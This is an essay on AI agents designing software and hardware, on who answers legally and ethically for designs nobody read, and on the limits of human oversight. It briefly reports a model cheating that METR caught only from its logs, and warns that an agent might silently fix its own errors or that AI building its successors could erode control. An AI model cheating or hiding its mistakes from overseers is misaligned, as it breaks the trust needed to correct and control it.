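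*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the Alignment Forum, objects that people would still own the companies and could tax whatever AI systems earned. If AI did what its owners wanted, power would probably become concentrated in a few people, which is a serious danger but leaves some humans in charge. The few dozen people running the leading states and AI companies could ask truthful AI advisers where events were heading, and they would be few enough to agree on a response. The notes estimate that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

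The point about ownership is a good one, since a factory owner can profit from machines or sell them without understanding them. A defender of the theory could reply that formal authority may outlast real influence, as it has for the British monarch, who has no say in many things the government does in his name. Another argument in the notes is that a gradual danger leaves time to respond, with AI's help. This is more reassuring about laws and taxes, which a parliament can change in months, than about skills, since a country that stopped training chip designers would need years to produce experienced ones.

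Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a different criticism. He argues that gradual scenarios include the feedback that makes matters worse but omit the feedback that would slow or stop the decline. People organise against changes they dislike, and they react to what they expect as well as to what has already happened, so resistance can come early. As one sign of this, Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Jedlička's criticism makes a slow, unopposed decline seem unlikely, but he also expects that fear of advanced AI could itself cause major social conflict.

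### AI that designs its successors

The critics' assumption that there will be time to respond would be less convincing if AI progress sped up sharply. This might happen if AI systems designed the chips and software that their successors run on. Tom's Hardware sees an early form of this loop in chipmaking, though people still decide what each processor should be. Anthropic warns in *When AI builds itself* that if AI could fully build its own successors, the risk of people losing control might increase.

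Such a loop doesn't have to run away. Each improvement may be harder to find than the last, or research may have to wait for computing power, data or human judgement. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask whether progress would keep accelerating with no growth in outside inputs such as researchers and computers. With some simplification, their condition is:

r × e × c > 1

Here r measures how well research effort turns into more efficient algorithms, and it is about 1 based on recent growth rates. When algorithms become about 2.7 times as efficient, AI gains c points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many tests. The estimate for c is about 6.5. The uncertain number is e, the proportional increase in research effort when AI gains one more point. The condition holds if e is above 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 percent.

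Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate e from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. The index rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. If the whole productivity gain came in that period, each point raised productivity by about 9 percent, since 1.09 to the 16th power is roughly 4. By this estimate, the feedback is not yet self-sustaining.

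The fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, so the true average is probably lower than 9 percent. But the average covers more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point has been growing, so the latest figure could be higher. Two of the paper's authors, writing for METR (2026), call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The paper also leaves separate research on hardware to future work, so the estimate excludes what agents might add by designing better chips. That part of the loop would be slower anyway, because a factory has to make the chips.

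People could lose their understanding of AI systems even if AI development did not speed up, because agents could write more of each new version. Faster development would leave people less time to study each version before the next replaced it. Cunningham and colleagues think the speedup would probably come first in work that computers can easily check, such as software and mathematics. Agents might then produce far more code while people got no better at judging whether it did what they needed.

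### Why it may not come to catastrophe

Agents may repair their mistakes faster than people can, as the speed of Bun's translation suggests. If a company can restore its service in minutes, it matters much less that nobody there understood the fault. In the hospital example, though, the tests had passed each time, so working faster would only have produced more wrong repairs.

Backups can help even if nobody finds the cause of a failure. The hospital could keep last year's version of its program ready to run, along with enough trained staff to manage on paper for a week. In another programme that GAO investigated, NNSA no longer made a material needed for the B61 bomb and had failed to produce a substitute. After the military relaxed a requirement, NNSA could take the original material from bombs it was dismantling. An older version of a program can also serve as a fallback if it still works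 with everything around it, and it is a stronger safeguard than a second product from the same model.

The industries that could do the most harm are often slow to change. In 2000 the Navy strongly preferred Fogbank to a cheaper, simpler substitute because Fogbank had a record in nuclear tests. Customers this cautious are unlikely to accept a reactor control system just because an agent's tests have passed. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish between AI being able to do a job and companies using it, since regulation and habit can keep people employed long after AI can do their work. But caution about whole products may not extend to their parts. A cautious power company could receive code that nobody has read in a routine update from a supplier, much as users of Claude Code received the translated Bun.

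As a last resort, people could discard a design they don't understand and have agents build another from the specification. The new design might avoid an accidental fault even if nobody had found it, and using a different model with independent tools would offer some protection against shared or hidden faults. But as with any regenerative software, the result can only be as complete as the specification. The hospital's rebuilt program could stop the double doses but lose a warning about two drugs that patients shouldn't take together, because nobody had included it in the specification.

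## Who answers for a design that no person made or read?

When engineers design a product themselves and it injures someone, their company can usually compensate the victim and take the blame, and the engineers can explain what they did and why. If an agent designed the product, one person may have to pay, another may take the blame and a third may have to find out what happened. In some cases there may be nobody to do one of these things.

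### A water heater that scalds

Suppose a small German company makes electric water heaters. Two employees write a specification for a new controller, the circuit that switches the heating element on and off. Their specification says the water must never exceed 60°C. An agent from an AI company writes the controller's program and the tests for it. All the tests pass, and the product manager, who can't program, approves the release without anyone having read the code.

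A year later, a power cut lasting a third of a second restarts the controller in a customer's flat. The agent had tested long power cuts but not short ones. After the restart, the program keeps using the last temperature it stored instead of taking a new reading, so it never switches the element off. The water reaches 80°C, which is too cool to trip the heater's mechanical cut-out, and it burns the customer badly when she steps into the shower.

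The easiest question is who pays. The company sold a dangerous heater, and under European law the customer doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. But if the company has gone bankrupt without insurance, she may get nothing.

Blame is harder to assign. The employees who wrote the specification gave the right limit. The product manager followed the company's procedure and could not have found the fault by looking at the code. The AI company told its customers to check the agent's output. The director who decided that nobody needed to read the program is probably the best candidate for blame, but many people would call the decision reasonable if other manufacturers worked the same way and the tests looked thorough.

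At first, nobody can explain the accident. The program is ordinary code, so an outside programmer could probably find the fault in a few days. That programmer could then explain the accident, but would not be to blame for it or owe the customer anything. Even then, the AI company may not know why the agent wrote the code that way, and the heater company may have deleted the records of the agent's work.

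The task of answering for a real accident was divided in a similar way. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber settled with her family. Prosecutors did not charge the company, but they charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates accidents, explained the crash. It found that the software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept reclassifying her, and so failed to predict that she would cross the car's path.

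### Is there a responsibility gap?

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines would create a "responsibility gap". People are normally responsible for what a machine does only if they can know how it will behave and have some control over it. A learning machine can change its behaviour after it leaves the factory, so its maker and operator may be unable to predict what it will do. Matthias concluded that nobody would have enough control over some of its actions to be responsible for them, and that society would have to either give up such machines or accept that its traditional ideas of responsibility did not cover them.

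His argument applies only partly to the water heater. The agent is hard to predict in the way he described, but the controller it designed doesn't change after release, and the company had plenty of time to have someone read the program. Because the company chose not to look, its ignorance is a much weaker excuse than if it could not have known about the danger. A real gap seems more likely with a design that experts have studied and still can't explain, such as Adrian Thompson's tone circuit. Even then, a company that knowingly used such a circuit in a pacemaker could hardly claim to be blameless.

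Some philosophers deny that there is a responsibility gap. Deborah Johnson argued in 2015 that whether anyone is responsible for a machine depends on decisions people make, not on how complicated the machine is. Society can insist that designers answer for machines they can't fully predict, and can refuse machines for which nobody will answer. Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), points out that blame is only one way of holding someone responsible. People can also demand that a company justify its decisions or put things right.

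These replies work well for compensation and explanation, because a law can assign both duties in advance. They are less convincing about blame. A law that makes the product manager responsible for every line of a program she could not read gives her a duty, but it doesn't make her guilty of writing a bad program. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci (2021) treat gaps in culpability separately from gaps in accountability, which seems the better approach. Matthias may be right that some accidents will have no culprit, but someone can still be required to answer for them, as his critics say. This was already true of large companies, where many small, defensible decisions can add up to a disaster.

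The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worries more that the wrong person will be blamed for an automated system's failure than that nobody will. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", the person closest to the system takes the blame despite having had little control over what happened, and this protects the system's reputation and the company behind it.

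One of Elish's main cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel suggested it was shut, because the light showed only whether the valve had received power to open. The operators misunderstood the situation and made it worse, and much of the early criticism fell on them. Her other main case is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, leaving a startled crew to fly the plane.

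In the water heater case, the product manager is the obvious crumple zone. Her name is on the release form, and she learned about as much from "all tests passed" as the operators did from the light. But people near a failed machine can also be at fault. Vasquez had been looking at her phone, and the investigators named her inattention as the probable cause of Herzberg's death. They also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little to keep them from becoming complacent.

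A company can avoid creating a crumple zone by making sure the person who signs has enough time, skill and authority to refuse. It is less clear whether anyone can do that job for a large design made by an agent.

### What the manufacturer owes in Europe

Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), injured customers largely don't have to establish who was to blame. This Product Liability Directive replaces one from 1985 and covers products that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026. The original text read "after 9 December", as the summary in the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* still does, but a correction in May 2026 moved the date a day earlier.

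The Directive counts software as a product, along with digital manufacturing files, which contain what a machine needs to produce an object automatically, so a chip's GDSII file may well qualify. A manufacturer is anyone who develops or makes a product, "has a product designed or manufactured", or sells it under their own name. The heater company therefore can't escape liability by arguing that an agent designed the heater. It is also liable for faulty components it built into the heater, and no contract can remove its liability to the injured person.

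Under the Directive, a product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the product's design, its foreseeable use and the needs of the people it is meant for. The listed circumstances don't include whether a person read the design. A controller is therefore defective if it scalds people and not defective if it works safely, whether people reviewed its design carefully or never read it.

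The customer must still prove that the heater was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. Mondaq's *Defective by design* explains that this has often been difficult because manufacturers typically know much more about how their products work than the people injured by them do. So if a customer presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose its relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. It can also require the company to present the evidence in a form that is easy to understand.

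If nobody has read the design, the company may know no more about the fault than the customer does. It can hand over the code, the tests and any records of the agent's work, but it can't disclose an explanation that nobody has. If a court thought the cost proportionate, it might order the company to make thousands of lines of code easy to understand, which could mean paying an expert to study the program for the first time.

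The European Union also lets courts presume part of what the customer would otherwise have to prove. A court presumes a defect if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence, if the product does not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm the customer suffered, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during normal use. An 80°C shower from a heater with a 60°C limit would probably count as an obvious malfunction. If the product is defective and the damage is typical of that kind of defect, the court also presumes that the defect caused it.

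A further presumption covers less obvious cases. Suppose an agent designs the software of an insulin pump, and a patient who uses the pump becomes ill. The illness could have other causes, and even after disclosure her experts can't follow how the software calculates a dose. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for her to prove that the software is defective or that the defect made her ill, she only has to show that this is likely, and the court must then presume it.

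The company can rebut any of these presumptions, but to do that it usually needs to know how its own product works. A manufacturer that never learned how its pump works has to find out during the lawsuit before it can try to show that the dose was correct, and it loses if it can't. The Directive doesn't require anyone to understand a design, but it gives the company that sells it a financial reason to do so.

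A company can escape liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The test is objective, so it doesn't matter that the heater company never looked, because any competent programmer could have found the fault. The maker of a circuit that no expert could explain would have a better chance with this defence, which seems a perverse reward for choosing an incomprehensible design. But testing can reveal a defect even if nobody understands its cause, and countries may, within limits, refuse to allow the defence.

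The AI company's liability is less clear. Its agent is software and so a product, but the heater contains the program the agent wrote, not the agent itself. A victim might argue that a defective agent caused her injury, or that the AI company supplied a defective component. The AI company would probably reply that it sold a general tool, which the heater company used to develop the program. Courts have not yet settled this. If both companies are liable, the victim can claim the full amount from either, and the one that paid can try to recover money from the other.

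The Directive also leaves many losses uncovered. It protects people, not companies, and excludes property used only for professional purposes. If the heater flooded a hair salon and ruined its chairs, the owner would have to rely on other law or a contract. So would a company whose business data leaked because of a fault in access-control software that nobody had read, the kind of software StrongDM's method might produce.

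### Must somebody oversee the agent?

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems themselves, mostly according to how dangerous their use is. Article 14 requires human oversight of systems the Act classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* states that this oversight aims to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and that oversight measures should be proportional to the system's risks, autonomy and context. Under the text in INNOQ's *Article 14*, an unofficial copy, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use.

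The law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces a more detailed paragraph, under which the people in charge of oversight must be able to properly understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor it for anomalies. They must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

None of this applies yet. Companies were due to comply from August 2026, but the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems in a set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus. According to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to a list of sensitive uses in Annex III of the Act, including recruitment, credit scoring and critical infrastructure. They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI systems that are safety components of products such as lifts, toys and medical devices, or that are such products themselves.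 The legislators blamed the postponement on late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. A system already on the market by the relevant date generally has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards.

An agent that designs an ordinary water heater does not seem to fit either category. Product design isn't one of the sensitive uses The Legal 500 lists, and the agent isn't a component of the heater, because its work ends before the heater reaches the shop. The finished controller is a conventional program with no AI in it, so Article 14 would not cover it either. If an agent designed an AI-based safety system for a lift, the safety system would be high-risk, but the agent probably still would not be. An agent that stayed connected to the lift and changed its safety software during operation would be much more likely to count as high-risk. Mondaq's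 *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* notes that machinery follows somewhat different rules, so factory robots would need separate analysis.

Even where Article 14 applies, it requires people to understand the AI system they oversee, but not necessarily everything it produces. An engineer could know an agent's strengths and weaknesses very well and still be unable to explain a circuit it designed. The companies that develop the models behind such agents already have duties, including technical documentation, but these concern the model and not the heater.

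### Suing in the United States

The United States has no equivalent of the Directive, and each state has its own product liability law. In most states, a company that sells a defective product is liable for the injuries it causes even if the company was careful. In many states, an injured person who claims a design defect has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. That would be easy for the heater, since the program only needed to take a new reading after a restart. It could be much harder for a design that nobody understands, because the injured person's experts would have to redesign something they can't explain.

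American courts already give both sides broad access to each other's documents. In *Bookout v. Toyota*, an Oklahoma case about a Camry that crashed after accelerating unexpectedly, a software expert who had studied the car's source code testified that a memory error could have left the throttle open. The jury awarded $3 million in 2013. The claimants could explain the suspected fault without the original programmers' help because the code was available and someone was willing to pay an expert to read it. Courts in many states also let a jury infer a defect when the accident is of a kind that normally happens only with a defective product, much as European courts can now do.

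The law is less settled on whether software alone counts as a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against the makers of the chatbot app Character.AI to go ahead. That September, two senators introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products under federal law.

According to a Stanford Law School article, product liability, professional licensing and warranties do not account for software that no person has reviewed. If an error in agent-written code made StrongDM's software fail, it would be unclear, in the article's view, whether the engineers who designed the software factory, the AI provider or the company that sold the product would be liable. This probably overstates the uncertainty about a heater that burns someone, since the company that sold it is the natural defendant however it produced the design. But the article is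 right about much business software. When software causes only financial losses, American courts generally leave the customer to rely on the contract, and suppliers usually sell software "as is" and limit their liability as far as they can.

These clauses have hardly changed since the days when engineers wrote and reviewed every line. A customer who asks how the software was made may be told truthfully that agents wrote it and other agents tested it against imitation services, but have no way to judge whether that is good enough. No industry standard defines a sufficient satisfaction score. The article suggests that a confident supplier could instead offer a warranty tied to its test scores or to the accuracy of its imitation services. Such a warranty would be useful evidence of how far a dark factory's operator trusts its own checks. Nobody has offered one yet, partly because insurers have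 no model for pricing the risk and investors would see the warranty as voluntarily taking on liability.

### Aircraft, cars and the engineer's seal

Liability law mostly applies after someone is hurt. Aircraft makers, however, must satisfy a regulator before an aircraft enters service, and carmakers follow similar engineering standards. In both industries, much of the work of complying is showing who decided what, and why.

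The main standard for aircraft software is DO-178C, which aviation authorities in the United States and Europe accept as a way to meet their safety rules. It sorts software into five levels by the harm a failure could cause. Level A software, whose failure could be catastrophic, has to meet 71 objectives, while level D software, whose failure would have minor effects, has to meet 26. DO-254 sets out a comparable process for electronic hardware, including custom chips and FPGAs.

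Under DO-178C, teams working on critical software must trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and trace every piece of code back to a requirement. If developers add behaviour that doesn't come from a higher-level requirement, they must justify it and pass it to the people who assess the whole system's safety. Verkor's agent gave its processor a fast multiplier that nobody had requested. A similar addition to a flight computer could be acceptable, but someone would have to notice it before it could be justified and assessed.

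Passing tests is not enough under DO-178C either. The standard requires reviews or analyses of the requirements, the architecture and the code, with independence for the most important checks, meaning that someone other than the developer carries them out. A tool may do the equivalent of a person's check. A supplement, DO-333, also allows formal proof to replace some reviews and tests. So DO-178C doesn't strictly require a person to read every line, but a flight-control program would not meet the standard if its makers could show only that an agent's tests had passed.

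A manufacturer could try to have the agent approved. When a tool replaces a step in the process and nobody checks its output, the manufacturer must qualify the tool by showing that it is reliable enough for that job. For a tool that could put an error into level A software, this is about as demanding as developing the software itself. Engineers would have to state what the tool should do in every relevant situation and demonstrate that it does so. It is hard to see how they could do this for a language model. It is easier to let the agent write the code and then verify everything it produces, as aviation companies already tend to do with compiler output.

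Carmakers use ISO 26262, which is similar but a little more flexible. Teams ask whether an error in a tool could put a fault into the vehicle or hide one. If it could, they estimate how likely they are to catch the error later. A tool whose errors they would almost certainly catch needs no qualification. An engineering agent could therefore do a lot of work on a car if the later checks were strong. But teams would struggle to justify that level of confidence if the main check were a second agent, which might make the same mistakes.

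Regulators have recently focused on AI inside the product. ISO published a specification on AI in road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800, almost a year before the European Union Aviation Safety Agency proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in November 2025. These documents mainly cover systems that run a trained model during operation. An agent that writes a conventional program but is not part of the finished aircraft mostly raises the older question of how to qualify a tool.

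American engineering licensing rules make one person responsible for a design. For buildings, bridges and many other works that affect the public, a licensed professional engineer must sign and seal the plans, and may do so only for work done under their "responsible charge". The National Society of Professional Engineers takes this to mean active involvement from conception to completion. The engineer must make the engineering decisions personally or direct and control the people who make them. Reviewing finished drawings without having taken part in the design is not enough.

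By this definition, an engineer could not seal a bridge design that an agent had produced overnight, even after reading every page the next morning. That is stricter than DO-178C, under which a careful review could count for a lot. An engineer who set the agent's direction at each stage and made the main choices would have a better case for sealing the design, though it is unclear whether directing an agent counts as directing the people who do the work. The society's ethics board considered the case of an engineer who used AI to prepare design documents and reviewed them only cursorily. The board did not object to the use of AI, but it found the lack of proper review unethical.

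Responsible charge would make little difference to the water heater or to most chips and software. Most states exempt engineers who work on their employer's own products from licensing, and few programmers have held an engineering licence. Agents have therefore advanced furthest mostly in professions where the rule about who is responsible for a design is less clear.

### A name on every patch

In *Skills for the future software profession*, Roychoudhury, Kang and Ray (2026) summarise discussions with researchers and companies in Singapore and New York. They expect future software work to depend on an "authorship policy" under which human programmers remain liable and responsible for the correctness, security and maintainability of agents' code and tests. But the participants also observed that developers increasingly accept AI-generated code with little scrutiny. If they do so under an authorship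 policy, many programmers would become moral crumple zones, meaning they would take the blame for failures they had little control over.

Open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and offer to change, have gone further in applying such policies. LLVM, a widely used collection of compiler tools, lets contributors use any tool, but they must read and review everything a language model produces before asking anyone else to look at it. The contributor "is always the author and is fully accountable", and should be able to answer questions about the work. The policy bans agents that act in the project's online spaces without human approval, except for a bot that maintains certain build files. It also forbids using AI on the easy problems set aside for beginners, because newcomers learn the code by solving them.

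LLVM adopted the policy mainly to protect its reviewers. LLVM's *Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions* reports that nuisance contributions made with language models increased during 2025. Anyone can generate a large change in minutes, while the volunteer who reviews it may need hours. The policy therefore requires a human author to vouch that each contribution is worth that time. LLVM also accepts other evidence of quality. One of its examples of a good contribution includes a proof from Alive2, a tool that checks whether an optimisation preserves a program's meaning.

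The Linux kernel has a stricter formal requirement that every change carry a "Signed-off-by" line, in which the contributor certifies the right to submit the code. The current version of *AI Coding Assistants*, in the kernel documentation, says that AI agents must not add this line, because only humans can legally make the certification. The person who submits the change must review all the AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it. An assistant that finds a bug may write and test a fix, but it must leave the result to a person rather than send anything itself. *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, in the same documentation, adds that contributors must understand and be able to defend everything they submit.

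For most of 2026 the kernel maintainers also asked contributors to mark AI-assisted changes with an "Assisted-by" line. Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) reports that only 1,884 of 18,533 changes (about 10 percent) in one development cycle had the line, although one senior developer guessed that 90 percent of contributors were using language models. Some contributors had never heard of the rule, and others feared a hostile reaction. The maintainers agreed in October to drop the line, and it has since disappeared from the documentation.

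Laurent Pinchart, a kernel developer, objected that a rule can tell people what a project expects even if some of them break it. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, replied that he expects people to understand what they are doing, whatever tools they use. The maintainers can test understanding by asking questions, but they cannot reliably detect which tools someone used. Their guidelines still ask contributors to describe the tools and prompts behind a generated change.

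Other projects have made different choices. Hackaday's *New Linux Kernel Rules Put The Onus On Humans* (2026) reports that NetBSD, another operating system, has banned AI-generated code, while Mesa, a graphics project, requires contributors to understand the generated code they submit. LWN describes a draft Debian resolution that would require contributors to "fully understand" AI-assisted work and vouch for its technical merit, security and usefulness.

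The contributor who signs promises to explain the code and help repair it, but is unlikely to pay if the code injures someone. Open-source licences typically disclaim liability, and the European Directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. But a company that builds such code into a heater must answer for it.

A contributor's understanding may also be lost when their involvement ends. In October 2026, according to Linux Stans, Torvalds received a bug report about kernel code so obscure that he could not follow it. He used a language model to make sense of it, and a test program then confirmed the bug and found three more. All four bugs dated from 2013, long before AI agents were writing code.

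## Can a human still be in the loop?

The Linux kernel's rules depend on a person who can examine an agent's work and refuse it. That person needs the authority to stop a release, time to check it, information about what the agent did, and the competence to recognise a mistake. The product manager in the water heater case had the authority, but she couldn't read the program, so more time or information would hardly have helped her.

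Authority is the easiest of these to keep. A company can add an approval step to almost any agent's workflow, and even after a fully autonomous run, somebody can decide whether to release the result. But a right to refuse is of little use if the consequences of refusing are unacceptable. An engineer who rejects a chip layout the day before its slot at the factory may delay the product by months, and the hospital staff could not switch off their prescription program without harming patients.

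An overseer has plenty of information, but much of it comes from the agent. A busy overseer will be tempted to read the agent's summary instead of the logs, and METR found out how GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated only by looking at what the model had actually done. An overseer therefore needs some evidence, such as a simulator's own records or a test that someone else has run, which the agent can't write or edit. Such evidence is still possible under full automation, but the overseer's time and competence are much harder to preserve.

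### Reading 535,496 lines

Jason Cohen's *Best Kept Secrets of Peer Code Review* (2006) reports on 2,500 code reviews at the network company Cisco. Reviewers found faults best when they read fewer than 300 lines an hour, and Cohen advised them to stop after 60 to 90 minutes. His company sold code review software, but Chris Kemerer and Mark Paulk (2009), who analysed reviews by programmers on a training course, recommended reading only 200 lines an hour.

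At Cohen's speed, reading the Bun code that agents translated in 11 days would take:

535,496 lines ÷ 300 lines per hour ≈ 1,785 hours

Reading the old code would take one person about 45 working weeks. Finishing within the 11 days would take 20 people reading for eight hours every day, or 108 people if each read for only 90 minutes a day. The translation added about a million lines, which would take one person 83 weeks to read.

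Sumner estimated that three engineers would have needed a year to translate the code by hand. The same three could have read the new code in about 28 weeks, so requiring people to read every line would have eliminated most of the time saved, but not all of it. That delay might be well worth accepting for code that controls a pacemaker, but a company with competitors is unlikely to accept it for a tool that runs JavaScript.

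### Where the work piles up

In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized business-software company told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the average active developer was producing 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025, and the company labelled about 90 percent of them as AI-authored. It is unclear exactly how much of the increase AI caused, because developers chose when and how heavily to use it. The paper's main estimate is that AI made each developer about 1.5 times as productive by this measure.

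The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold:

load per reviewer = 3.1 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 2 times the earlier load

The typical pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so the amount of code per reviewer more than doubled.

The company coped mainly by handing reviews to software. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19 to 84 percent. People commented on 39 percent of pull requests before the change and 21 percent afterwards. The median reviewer approved roughly twice as many changes without commenting, but still commented in about three reviews a month, which looks like a limit on human attention that output targets can't raise.

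Quality did not visibly suffer. Developers didn't have to undo a larger share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to fix a bug than to add a feature in the days after merging AI-authored code. But these measures only detect problems that appear quickly, so they would miss a security hole that nobody had found yet, or code that nobody could safely change a year later. Reviewers also did not simply approve AI's work. After He and colleagues controlled for author, month and size, AI-authored changes attracted about 9 percent more human comments and took about 20 percent longer to go from first human review to merge.

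Code in public projects gets even less review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61 percent of the pull requests that agents wrote in popular repositories, and agents wrote 72 percent of the comments on the rest. Some maintainers may have read the code without leaving a comment. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79 percent of the merged changes that people and AI had made together received no review or comment from anyone but the contributor. Projects approved these joint changes faster and with less scrutiny when they came from people who had done little previous work on the code than when they came from core members.

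The delay continues after review. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They found that, with the arrival of autonomous agents, AI tools had cumulatively increased commits (saved changes to code) by 180 percent, but projects by only 50 percent and releases by only 30 percent. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total use did not rise.

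Demirer and colleagues think that people further down the line hold up the rest, and they estimate an elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort of 0.25. This measures how easily one can replace the other, and 0.25 is low. The formula economists commonly use shows how low. If AI effort A and human effort H matter equally and both start at 1, an elasticity of 0.25 gives:

output = (½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

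Doubling A while H stays the same raises output by 21 percent. Multiplying A by ten raises it by only 26 percent, and increasing A further adds almost nothing. The equal weights are only an illustration, and "human effort" here includes deciding what to build and finding users as well as reviewing. But on these figures, a company whose agents are already fast would gain more by reducing the load on its people than by buying more agents. It could do that by helping them review better or by no longer asking them to review, which is easier under pressure.

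### The skills of the person in reserve

A company might let agents handle routine work and keep experienced engineers for emergencies. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why this arrangement tends to undermine itself. Bainbridge, a psychologist, studied the operators of automated factories and power plants. Designers automated whatever they could because they thought operators were unreliable, then left the operators with the tasks that were too hard to automate, including taking over when something went wrong.

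An operator who takes over needs more skill than usual because the situation is unusual. But people retrieve knowledge easily only if they use it often, and they learn which knowledge works by acting on it and seeing the result. An operator who has spent a year watching a machine run smoothly has done neither. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day worked partly because their supervisors had once run them by hand, and that a later generation would lack those skills.

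Operators also need to know what the plant is currently doing. Those who ran a process by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who has to take over suddenly lacks that knowledge. An engineer who first opens an agent's design when it fails would be in much the same position.

Watching for rare faults is also hard. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a nearly unchanging display for more than about half an hour. An alarm can detect faults instead, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm breaks. Asking operators to keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. A control system may also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. Similarly, an agent that repairs its own mistakes without reporting them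 could lead its overseers to underestimate how often it makes them.

Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' hand-flying was a little rusty but largely intact, even though many of them rarely practised it. They had more trouble with thinking tasks, such as keeping track of the plane's position without the map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. If engineering is like flying, people may keep writing decent code for years after they can no longer work out why a large system is failing.

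Doctors may lose skill much faster. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In examinations done without AI, experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of patients in the three months before the clinics introduced it, and in 22.4 percent in the three months after. The 95 percent confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The study wasn't randomized, so a change in workload or patients could explain part of the fall. It also can't show whether the doctors would recover with practice.

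A pilot may have seconds to respond, and Bainbridge was writing mainly about people who had to act while a process was running, but an engineer who reviews a design before release can usually take another week. If reviewers lack time, it is mostly because the company chose not to give them more, which is easier to correct than a lack of skill.

### When the machine is usually right

Even competent overseers tend to go along with a machine that is usually right, a tendency known as automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated breast X-rays with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The most experienced readers chose the correct category for 82 percent of the images when the suggestion was right, but for only 46 percent when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figure fell from 80 to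 20 percent.

*Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (Sankaranarayanan, 2026) cites a field experiment with 758 management consultants. AI improved their work on tasks it could do well. On a task chosen to be beyond its abilities, consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer than those without. The consultants could not reliably tell in advance which kind of task they had, and an engineer reviewing an agent's design is in much the same position.

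In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2021) examines 41 policies that require a person to oversee the algorithms governments use in their decisions. Drawing on evidence of this kind, he argues that people generally can't do what these policies ask of them. He also argues that the policies make it easier to adopt a bad algorithm, because the agency can point to the person who is supposed to catch the algorithm's mistakes, and both agency and vendor can blame that person when mistakes get through.

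Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all and to produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would review both. He is writing about decisions about people, where often nobody can test whether the algorithm was right. Engineers can run millions of tests on a processor before anyone buys it, so weak human review does less damage there. But his demand for evidence suits engineering well. A company that advertises a human in the loop could plant faults in some of its agents' designs and publish the share that its reviewers catch. The European rules for high-risk systems in Article 14 name automation bias as a danger, though knowing about a bias protects only weakly against it.

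### Approving only what can't be undone

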